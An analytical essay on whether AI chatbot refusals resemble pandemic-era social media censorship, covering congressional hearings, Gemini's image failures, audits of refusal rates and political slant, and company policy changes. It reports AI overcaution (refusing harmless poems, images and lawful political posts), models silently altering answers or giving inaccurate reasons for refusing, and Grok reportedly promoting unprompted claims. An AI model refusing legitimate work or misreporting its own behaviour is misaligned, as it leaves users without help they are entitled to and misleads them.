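Jordan made the COVID-19 comparison explicit later, while questioning Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. "Go back to COVID," Jordan said. "You couldn't even say, I wonder if this thing came from a lab?" He said anyone who raised the question "got censored". Lukianoff answered with an example from ChatGPT. FIRE surveys students about which speakers colleges should allow on campus, and when its staff put the survey questions to ChatGPT, the model called one question inappropriate. "It treats us like children, not citizens," Lukianoff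 said.

Jordan exaggerated, since YouTube had no such ban and Facebook's later rules exempted open questions. But the exchange shows why the comparison appealed to people who were not just repeating a party line. In both cases, a company had treated a legitimate question as something to keep from the public.

Lukianoff, who describes himself as a liberal, was mainly worried about future regulation. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* (Lukianoff, 2024), he warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a few people decide which ideas and questions AI may handle, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", meaning the effort to make models behave as intended. He wanted many competing models, so that no one company's biases would shape what everybody reads. His argument was more careful than Andreessen's, which equated safety with censorship. Lukianoff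 told the subcommittee that he liked parts of Biden's AI order but objected to its assumption that hate speech should be regulated. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said of the same order that "they are literally trying to ban math and powerful computers". The order banned neither, and its strictest provision required developers of the very largest models to tell the government about their safety tests.

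The Democrats mostly declined to discuss AI. Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the hearing part of a "merry-go-round", and she and her colleagues spent much of their time on Donald Trump's plans for a second term. Gerry Connolly of Virginia accused the Republicans of projection. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida said that seven hearings had produced no real evidence that the government had silenced conservatives. Daniel Goldman of New York claimed that every witness interviewed in private had denied that the government ever "coerced, pressured, or threatened" a social media company.

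Goldman's claim went too far, since the White House put plenty of pressure on Facebook in its emails, whether or not that amounted to coercion. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, told him that she had "receipts", but she gave a poor example, the 2021 White House request that Twitter remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

Norman Eisen, a former ambassador and the Democrats' witness, argued that the First Amendment allows officials to tell AI companies their views about safety and to fund AI research as they would research on any other technology. He was right that persuasion is legal, but his argument does not cover officials who attach threats to their views, as Republicans said had happened with Facebook.

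### The praise poems

Lukianoff's best-known evidence was a test that he called comical. FIRE asked ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jordan was the best politician in the country, and it refused. FIRE then made the same request for every member of the committee. Lukianoff told Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, that ChatGPT had refused "only for Republicans". The refusals he named were for Jordan and Dan Bishop of North Carolina. ChatGPT did write poems about Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman, but Lukianoff called those poems "generic".

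When Bishop asked to hear about it again, Lukianoff said that the answers differed from one attempt to the next, but that ChatGPT had consistently praised Democrats when asked. He expected critics to reply that they had got a different result, and said that FIRE had screenshots.

Lukianoff did not say which version of ChatGPT his staff had used, how many times they had asked about each member, or how they had decided that a poem was generic. His written testimony doesn't mention the test. The subcommittee had 12 Republicans and nine Democrats, so if ChatGPT had refused requests about two of its 21 members at random, both would have been Republicans about 31% of the time. If the two generic poems are counted as well, all four members would have been Republicans about 8% of the time. A single round of requests would be weak evidence of political bias. Many rounds with the same result would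 be much stronger evidence, and his word "consistent" suggests he ran more than one, but he gave no count.

Minutes after he first described the test, Plaskett produced a poem praising Jordan, which her staff had generated with ChatGPT. Jordan stopped her from reading it aloud. By the end of the hearing she had entered 12 poems into the record, about herself and every Republican on the subcommittee except Warren Davidson, who had just joined.

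Her staff had used ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for poems "on how" each member was the best politician, whereas Lukianoff described asking "about why". They also added a state to some names, as in "Wyoming's Congresswoman Harriet Hageman", which may have helped the model write something specific about a less famous politician. A lack of information could explain Hageman's generic poem in the first test, but it doesn't explain Gaetz's result well, because he was very well known.

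The 12 poems show that ChatGPT could praise these Republicans, but they don't rule out earlier refusals. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won't Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* reports getting a poem from the prompt without trouble and concludes that Lukianoff's claim was untrue. One successful attempt doesn't justify that conclusion, because a model that refuses one time in three would still comply for most people who try it once.

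Techdirt's legal objection was better. OpenAI is a private company and may offer a model that praises only one party. The First Amendment would apply only if an official had induced OpenAI to refuse, and nobody at the hearing suggested that one had. Even if Lukianoff's concern about biased models was justified, it would not by itself support the subcommittee's accusation against the government.

### Gemini's images

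Later that month, Google's chatbot Gemini became a much clearer example of a model going wrong when it drew historical people with implausible races, including a black George Washington. It also refused some harmless requests. According to Benzinga, it would not draw a German soldier from the 1930s because such imagery "can be harmful", and it refused to draw Abraham Lincoln on a jet ski without giving a specific reason.

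Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February 2024 and explained the problems the next day. It said it had deliberately tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was obviously out of place, which led to the strange pictures. Google also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and was refusing innocuous requests because it treated them as sensitive.

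Andreessen returned to Gemini that December in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. UnHerd (2024) reported him saying that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning and had gone through "a hyper-accelerated version" of what happened to social media. He called this "100% intentional" and cited the black George Washington. The Free Press page for *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* advertises his view that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign against online censorship, reported that he also claimed many of the people who had moderated social media now did the same job at AI companies. David Sacks, whom Trump had just chosen as his adviser on AI, shared a clip of the interview.

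Andreessen was right that Google had meant to diversify the pictures, but Google's explanation contradicts him on the refusals. His account is also hard to reconcile with the one House Republicans were about to publish. He said that these companies "were born woke" and "were born to be censorship machines". If so, they hardly needed government pressure to censor, but the subcommittee had no constitutional complaint without that pressure.

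### *Censorship's Next Frontier*

The Select Subcommittee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report by the committee's Republican staff, on 18 December 2024, about a week after the interview. It contains the fullest version of the COVID-19 comparison that Congress has produced.

The staff begin with the moderation of posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election, which they treat as a precedent for AI. They then distinguish between AI that officials or platforms use to censor people, such as the NSF's projects, and AI models that are themselves censored. Most of the argument concerns the second danger, which is new. A model that won't discuss a subject, or will discuss it only from one side, could influence millions of people without anyone removing a post.

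The staff blamed the Biden administration for this danger. They wrote that it had regulated AI models "directly and indirectly" by pressing developers to promote equity, prevent discrimination by algorithms and reduce biased or harmful answers, and that the companies then "raced to comply with the government's directives". Hageman (2026), who sat on the subcommittee, quotes the main passages in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*.

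The pandemic emails are a good reason to examine closely how the same administration treated AI companies, but they are not evidence of what officials said to those companies.

For AI, the staff rely mainly on public documents. One set is the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to test their models before release and to study risks such as harmful bias, and nine more companies signed up over the following year. Another set is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST advises companies on how to find and reduce the risks of AI, and companies are free to ignore its advice.

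The staff read all this as coercion. Their suspicion of the word "voluntary" had some basis. A company may worry about how it will look if it declines a White House invitation to make a promise, and Amazon's staff had changed their policy on books in the hope of goodwill from the same White House. The government also had some power over AI developers, since Biden's order required those with the largest models to report their safety tests.

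But power alone is not coercion, and the staff cite no message in which an official threatened an AI company over its model's answers, or even one comparable to Slavitt's ambiguous remark to Facebook about "considering our options". General advice about bias also falls well short of the control over a company's decisions that the Fifth Circuit's broader test requires.

It is also hard to show that the companies were reacting to the government, because OpenAI was already doing some of what it later promised. It hired outside experts to look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before the White House announced any commitments. Its limits on hateful and violent requests were older than the commitments too.

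Gemini is the report's most vivid case of a model that went wrong, but the staff connect its images to government pressure only with the words "may have". The order of events allows the connection, since Google signed the commitments in July 2023, Biden signed his order in October, and the pictures appeared in February 2024. But Google had published a principle against "unfair bias" in AI back in 2018, during Trump's first term, and it said in 2024 that it had tuned Gemini badly. For Amazon's books, the subcommittee had emails in which employees named the administration as the impetus. It had nothing similar for Gemini, so "may have" fairly describes the connection as a possibility.

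The staff's most consequential step is to extend the charge to pre-deployment testing. After saying that companies raced to comply, they add that the companies were "even allowing the government to inspect new AI models" before release. The inspections they mean are those of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their new models. The staff thus present these inspections as the furthest point of a campaign that began with concerns about equity and misinformation.

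In late 2024, the institute tested how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. Testing these abilities did not require asking the models about vaccines or Trump. The institute's agreements with the companies also gave it no power to block a release.

The Biden administration, however, had made it easy to confuse weapons testing with the regulation of speech. Biden's executive order on AI covered both civil rights and biological weapons. NIST's guidance on generative AI, published in July 2024, listed help with chemical and biological weapons alongside harmful bias and "information integrity", which includes misinformation. A reader who already distrusted the government over COVID-19 could reasonably wonder whether an office that started with weapons would later move on to speech. And if officials ever gained the power to delay a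 model, its developer might soften the model's political answers to please them, even if the tests covered only weapons. That would be a good argument for limiting what the office may test and ask for, but a much weaker one against testing at all.

The staff end with four recommendations. The government should stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when those decisions concern "misinformation" or "bias". It should not fund research into censorship. It should not work with foreign governments on AI rules that would suppress lawful speech, and it should avoid needless regulation that would give officials leverage over AI companies.

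The first two follow fairly directly from the pandemic and the NSF grants, and would not affect testing for weapons. The last is much broader, because almost any binding safety rule gives officials some leverage over the companies that must obey it. Its scope therefore depends on what counts as "needless". A legislator who accepted the whole argument could use it against a law on bioweapons tests as readily as against one on misinformation.

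### Jordan's letters and Cruz's report

By early 2025 Jordan had won most of what he wanted from the platforms. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 12 February, he celebrated that Facebook had dropped its fact-checkers and the Stanford Internet Observatory had closed. "What a difference a few years make," he said. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that platforms are private speakers who may exclude whatever they choose. He added that anyone who pressed them to carry right-wing views should also defend Elon Musk's critics on Musk's own platform. The private-speaker argument would also protect an AI company's choices about its model.

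The following month Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-analysis software company Palantir. They were the same 16 companies that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments.

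The letters were meant to find out "how and to what extent" the government had coerced or colluded with AI companies, but the subcommittee had already published its answer three months earlier. With Facebook and Amazon, the committee had obtained the emails first and drawn its conclusions from them. If the AI companies handed over anything comparable, it has not become part of the public argument. Hageman made the case again in July 2026, in an article that opens with "the COVID years" and promotes her own bill. She quoted the two reports from 2024 but no document from an AI company.

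Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, reached a similar conclusion in autumn 2025 by a different argument. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, his staff examined CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had passed complaints about election posts to social media companies. Their first example of a true story that Democrats dismissed as "fake news" is the lab-leak theory. They write that the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA now consider a lab leak the likely cause of the pandemic, but leave out that two of the three said so with low confidence.

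Cruz's staff use CISA to argue that an agency's mission can change. Congress created CISA unanimously in 2018 to protect networks and infrastructure, and within a few years its officials were concerned with what Americans posted online. The staff warn that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" are now turning to AI, and that a new AI agency could go the same way "regardless of who occupies the White House". Before Congress considers any new AI regulation, they want it to restrict the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute.

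This is a better argument than the one in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, because it doesn't depend on AI companies having been coerced already. CISA did move from security into speech, but that was a small step, since protecting elections led its staff to deal with false posts about how to vote. Testing whether a model can help make a virus has no such obvious link to policing its opinions. Congress could also keep the tests and prevent such a shift by writing into law what the testers may examine.

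The clearest threat to an AI company over its model's opinions came from a Republican. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI threatening to investigate it because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which Bailey called "objectively" wrong. He had the power to investigate, and he was objecting to a lawful answer on a matter of opinion. FIRE, Lukianoff's organisation, condemned the letter in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, arguing that officials have no business rewriting what an AI model produces. Bailey's office had also led the case against the Biden administration, which reached the Supreme Court, for allegedly putting the same kind of pressure on Facebook.

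## What chatbots refuse and how companies have loosened the limits

In early 2024, when House Republicans were holding hearings on AI censorship, chatbots did refuse a large share of lawful requests on contentious subjects. Most American models now refuse far less often. Several still give left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, but that is a different fault and has to be tested separately. The companies loosened their limits while Republicans were pressing them to do so, but it is much harder to show that the pressure caused the change.

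### How an audit works

Researchers audit chatbots by sending the same set of prompts to each model, and their choice of prompts largely determines the result. Requests for angry posts about transgender athletes will produce far more refusals than requests about encyclopedia articles, and neither set shows how often a model would refuse an ordinary user. Researchers usually test models through the developer's programming interface, which leaves out instructions that the public chatbot may add.

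A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, so researchers should send each prompt several times and report how many it refuses. Greg Lukianoff did not do this for his poem test. Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. "I can't help with that" clearly counts, but it is harder to classify an answer that argues for a policy when the user wanted a post against it, or one that buries the requested post in objections. Some researchers search the answers for stock refusal phrases, while others read every answer or have a second AI model grade them.

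To look for political bias, researchers use matched prompts, which make the same request about subjects on opposing sides, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show whether it treats the two sides differently. A hypothetical model that refuses 8 of 100 requests from the right and 2 of 100 matching requests from the left has an overall refusal rate of 5%, the same as a model that refuses 5 from each side, even though it refuses the right four times as often.

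Even a split of 8 to 2 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An unbiased model whose ten refusals fell at random would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 1,000 requests from each side and the same refusal rates, the split would be 80 to 20, which chance could not plausibly explain.

### The fall in refusals since early 2024

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested six leading chatbots in February 2024, the same month as Lukianoff's testimony and Gemini's historical pictures. Its researchers asked the chatbots for the main arguments behind controversial statements, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments or that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. They also asked for Facebook posts supporting and opposing those statements.

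The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to research quoted in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They were also generally willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other, although the researchers called their evidence for this anecdotal. The researchers deliberately chose speech that was lawful but likely to cause offence, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to everyday use. It does support the complaint that chatbots were declining to help with legitimate political argument.

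Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for the same think tank with eight newer models. They sent each model 64 prompts, of which 24 asked for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. On average the models refused about 17%. For three companies, the researchers could compare the share of prompts answered with the earlier results:

| Company | Arguments, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 | Facebook posts, 2025 | All prompts, 2024 | All prompts, 2025 |
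|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |

Most of the change was in requests for Facebook posts. In 2024 Anthropic's model supplied every argument the researchers asked for but would not write any posts, so users could already get the case against a policy but had to turn it into a post themselves.

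Meta's Llama 4 answered 95% of the prompts in 2025, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, answered all of them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 53%. The two Chinese models in the test were the only ones that refused to supply arguments, and they did so only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

The results from the two years are not strictly comparable because the researchers added prompts in between. In 2025 they also sent each prompt only once and only in English. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the share of prompts answered roughly doubled at both Anthropic and Google.

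How studies classify answers matters more. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University used a different rule in a companion chapter. They turned news headlines into questions, asked a GPT model and a DeepSeek model to argue each side, and found no refusals. But when they asked for social media posts answering "no" on 19 issues, both models wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time. When asked for "yes" posts, the GPT model wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and the DeepSeek model did so 13% of the time.

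Greene and Shapiro call this "soft" moderation. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' rule would have classified the same posts as refusals. A company could therefore report that its model never refuses, while a critic looking at the same answers could report that it refuses one request in five.

### Monitoring the same models for a summer

Dai and colleagues found much lower refusal rates between July and September 2025 because their request was much milder. They asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles word for word and reran the full set every two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the English articles.

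Among articles related to American politicians, GPT-4.1 most often refused to repeat those about Joe Biden, followed by those about Donald Trump and then Kamala Harris. This pattern would be surprising in a model built to protect Democrats. In about 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason, but more than 380 times it repeated an article longer than one it had refused for that reason.

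COVID-19 was among the three categories DeepSeek refused most often in English, but it was not in the top three for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A request for an encyclopedia article is unlikely to provoke a refusal, so this does not show how the OpenAI models would have handled a request to argue that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Still, the results give no sign that OpenAI had built the platforms' special caution about the pandemic into its models.

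Dai and colleagues may have undercounted GPT-5's refusals, because they searched mainly for stock phrases and left out answers that appeared to comply but silently replaced or cut part of the text. Newer models gave such answers more often, so some of the apparent fall from 3.9% to 1.2% may be a change from open refusals to hidden ones, which are worse for a user who doesn't notice.

The repeated runs also showed sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon afterwards.

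To check that the abortion result was not due to chance, the researchers ran several articles through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article included as a control. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular runs.

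The reruns make a real change likely but don't explain it. The researchers suggest a possible connection to a bill against abortion medication that Texas legislators passed on 3 September, but say this is speculation. GPT-5's stated reason concerned medical instructions and dosages, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is also poor evidence. If OpenAI was reacting to the Texas bill, Republican legislators there had made its models more restrictive, while Republicans in Washington were asking for fewer restrictions.

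### Matched requests from left and right

A model that rarely refuses can still treat different sides very unevenly, as a comparison of five models current in May 2026 shows. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of paired requests released by Anthropic to measure how often each model refused and how even-handed it was, meaning how often it helped both sides of a pair or declined both.

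| Model | Refusals | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 10% | 53% |

Gemini refused eight times as often as GPT-5.5 but was just as even-handed. Grok refused most often and was by far the least even-handed, which fits poorly with the theory that "woke" developers and their safety policies cause bias. However, the even-handedness score does not measure which side Grok favoured.

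Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also built their own test from 50 pairs of people and ideas. They asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each one was, and a second AI model judged whether the two answers had a similar tone. No commercial model in their main comparison scored above 48%. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular laws and movements.

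Some of these pairs are questionable. The researchers treat Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity, though Islam is not a left-wing religion and a developer might protect a religious minority for reasons unrelated to party. They also pair the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right Nick Fuentes. A conservative and a liberal could disagree about whether those two deserve equal treatment before seeing any of the answers.

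Their helpfulness measure has the same flaw as the 5% average in the invented example. Although they call it "Helpfulness Consistency", they grade each answer separately and take the mean, so a model that fully helped the left and didn't help the right at all would score 50%, the same as one that half helped everybody. The score also depends on which model grades the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64% when GPT-5.5 graded its helpfulness, but 45% when DeepSeek did.

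The most useful result may be that a small amount of training can reduce uneven treatment. With about 1,000 training prompts, Phan and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4% to none. Developers can therefore fix uneven treatment even where they did not intend it.

### Requests to criticise foreign rulers

The largest gap between matched requests in these audits was between groups of countries, not between Democrats and Republicans. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is by the Oversight Board, which also reviewed Meta's COVID-19 rules. It tested ten models from five companies, including Meta, by requesting protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

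ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles, but not against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where no law forbids criticism of foreign rulers. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the pamphlet about Trump anyway.

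The Board used only a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause. Models may have learned caution from text written under censorship, or developers may have trained them to avoid legal and physical risks to users. In a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, American academics found that models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. ABC News reports that they found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

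If the training data are responsible, a government can shape what a model refuses without contacting its developer. Rules against jawboning could not prevent this, because they apply only when an official has pressured a company. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Board's finding a real problem and contrasts it with the US Federal Trade Commission's "speculative" concern that companies secretly train models to distort facts.

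The Oversight Board draws a different lesson from social media than the House Republicans do. It wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, as some platforms do with requests about posts, and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. These proposals would make government pressure easier to detect without requiring companies to give up their safety policies.

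### Answers that lean without refusing

A model can answer every question and still favour one side. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen political questions, which researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people really ask. The newspaper counted how often the answers contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

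GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*). It gave only right-leaning arguments once, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the *Post*'s own article). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%.

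Chatbots with conservative branding can still lean left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

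These results and the refusal figures show why refusals and slant should be measured separately. GPT-5.5 almost never refused a political request and treated the two sides fairly evenly when told which one to argue. When it could choose its own arguments, it mostly chose left-wing ones. Gemini refused more often but was much more balanced when it answered. Politicians would therefore prefer GPT-5.5 if they judged models only by refusals, but Gemini if they cared about slant.

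The *Post*'s test has limits. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the newspaper restricted answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for a second opinion, although Gemini usually included one. The count also doesn't measure whether an argument is correct. An answer that reports the scientific consensus on climate change may count as left-leaning, and adding a weak counterargument would make it look more balanced without making it more accurate.

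The wording of a question also affects the results. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for instance with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved towards the politics of users who said they were liberal or conservative. Conservatives who use their own vocabulary may therefore see less left-leaning slant than an audit with neutral questions suggests.

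Omission is even harder to measure. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, collected 156,486 descriptions of political figures from 14 models in six languages. Only 3.3% were refusals. They counted information as missing if a description left out an achievement or accusation that most of the other models mentioned. This method can detect when one model omits a war crime that most others mention, but not when every model omits it.

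A chatbot can be politically slanted without anyone intending it. Phan and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be truthful also made them more left-leaning. This may be because the facts favour the left on some questions, or because the material used to teach truthfulness is biased. Either explanation is less sinister than Andreessen's claim that AI censorship was "100% intentional", but users still get slanted answers.

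### What the companies changed

OpenAI made its most prominent change in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. It revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, to embrace what it called "intellectual freedom". It wanted models to give thoughtful answers on politically sensitive subjects without promoting an agenda, though they would still decline to explain how to build a bomb. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control. It had already instructed models not to try to change anyone's mind in the first version of the document, from May 2024.

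OpenAI trained its earlier models largely to judge whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it put more weight on whether the answer itself was safe, so that the model could provide the harmless part of what a user wanted. Dai and colleagues confirmed that open refusals fell, as OpenAI had predicted. The new method may have produced some of the partial answers that the researchers left out of their count.

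OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It attributed this revision to the models' growing ability, whereas in February 2025 it had appealed to a principle of free inquiry.

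Meta was more direct about politics. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and attributed this to the training text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and it used Grok as a benchmark for political lean. Meta accepted the conservative complaint about bias but explained the bias in technical terms. Its figures came from its own tests, although Llama 4's 95% score in the Future of Free Speech audit also suggests that the model is permissive.

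Anthropic put most of its public effort into even-handedness. When it released its paired test in November 2025, it said that it wanted people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair and that it had trained models on related traits since early 2024. It was also addressing an ordinary product complaint eight months before Trump won the election. In March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models often refused harmless requests and presented fewer refusals as an improvement in its new ones.

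Anthropic gives the public version of Claude written instructions to be even-handed. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without them and found that the instructions raised its score for consistent tone from 39% to 51% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64% to 52%. Claude became more balanced partly by hedging more, so a user who wanted a forceful essay for either side got a weaker one.

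xAI made politics a selling point. Musk promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so the company needed no prompting from the Trump administration to advertise looser limits. But fewer limits did not guarantee neutrality. Greene and Shapiro note allegations that Grok had been set to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and that in 2025 it began promoting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, unprompted, after a change to its instructions.

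### Did political pressure cause the changes?

The case that political pressure led companies to loosen their limits rests largely on timing. OpenAI announced its commitment to intellectual freedom within a month of Trump's inauguration, and Meta began talking about left-wing bias soon afterwards. Both companies had plenty to gain from good relations with the new administration. In July 2025, the administration also gave them a commercial reason to appear neutral by announcing that it would buy only models it considered ideologically neutral.

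The audits don't show whether any improvement in openness came before or after the election. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ran its first test in February 2024 and its fuller follow-up in 2025, after the change of government. Its interim check in April 2025 found some models more open, but Trump had already been in office for over two months.

Google's record supports a less political explanation. Google had the largest overall gain in the audit, and in February 2024 it had admitted that Gemini was refusing harmless requests by mistake. That public embarrassment gave it a reason to fix the model whoever was president, and competition from more permissive models such as Grok gave it another.

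The results that Phan and colleagues report for older models do not show the steady rise in willingness to help with political requests after January 2025 that would be expected if pressure from the administration had been the main cause. OpenAI's helpfulness score rose from 67% for GPT-4.1 to 87% for GPT-5, fell to 51% for GPT-5.2 and recovered to 76% for GPT-5.5. Google's fell from 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores reflect hedging as well as refusals and depend on an AI judge, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply yielded to Washington.

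Most models did not move to the right either. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on political quizzes and finds that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington. That weakens the fear that companies retrained their models to suit Trump, though some may have tried and failed.

The same standard of proof should apply to both parties. The claim that Trump's return caused OpenAI or Meta to loosen their limits is inferred from the sequence of events, as was the House Republicans' claim about Gemini's pictures. No evidence comparable to the Facebook and Amazon emails of 2021 supports the claim about Trump.

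Companies probably loosened the limits for several reasons. Over-refusal annoyed customers, better training made it easier to avoid, and by 2025 a company that announced fewer limits could expect praise from the government. Politics probably had more influence on how companies described the changes than on whether they made them. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic did not cite the pandemic as a reason in 2025.

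## What polls show about limits on posts and on AI answers

Polls provide little evidence that the public shares the COVID-19 comparison, though politicians who make it often speak as if it does. Americans are divided by party over false information on social media, but they agree much more about AI, where large majorities want companies held responsible for serious harm. Researchers do not appear to have published any poll or experiment in which they asked the same people about both the pandemic rules and AI refusals, so any link has to be inferred from surveys on other subjects.

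### False information online, 2018 to 2025

The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans four times since 2018 whether the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or whether freedom of information should come first, even if people can then publish false information. Pew asks the same question about technology companies.

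Support for government action to restrict false information online was 39% in 2018, 48% in 2021, 55% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), based on 5,123 adults. Between 2018 and 2025, Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, withdrew the ban and ended most of its pandemic rules. Support was still 12 points higher in 2025 than in 2018, which suggests that these events did not turn the public as a whole against restricting false information.

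Republican support for government restrictions dropped for a while after Joe Biden took office in 2021. National support still rose that year, but only because Democratic support increased. The Republican drop is the best sign of a pandemic backlash in Pew's series, but the pandemic and the change of president both came between its first two surveys, so the figures can't separate their effects.

Republican support went from 39% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, which Pew considers relatively stable. But a lasting backlash should also have deepened in 2023 and 2024, while House Republicans were holding hearings on censorship. The gap between the parties narrowed from 31 points to 15, mainly because Democratic support fell from 70% to 58%.

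More people want technology companies to restrict false information than want the government to do it. Support for company action fell from 65% in 2023 to 60% in early 2025, with a drop from 81% to 73% among Democrats. Among Republicans it stayed at about 47%, even though the 2025 poll came weeks after Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme and Donald Trump signed his order against federal censorship.

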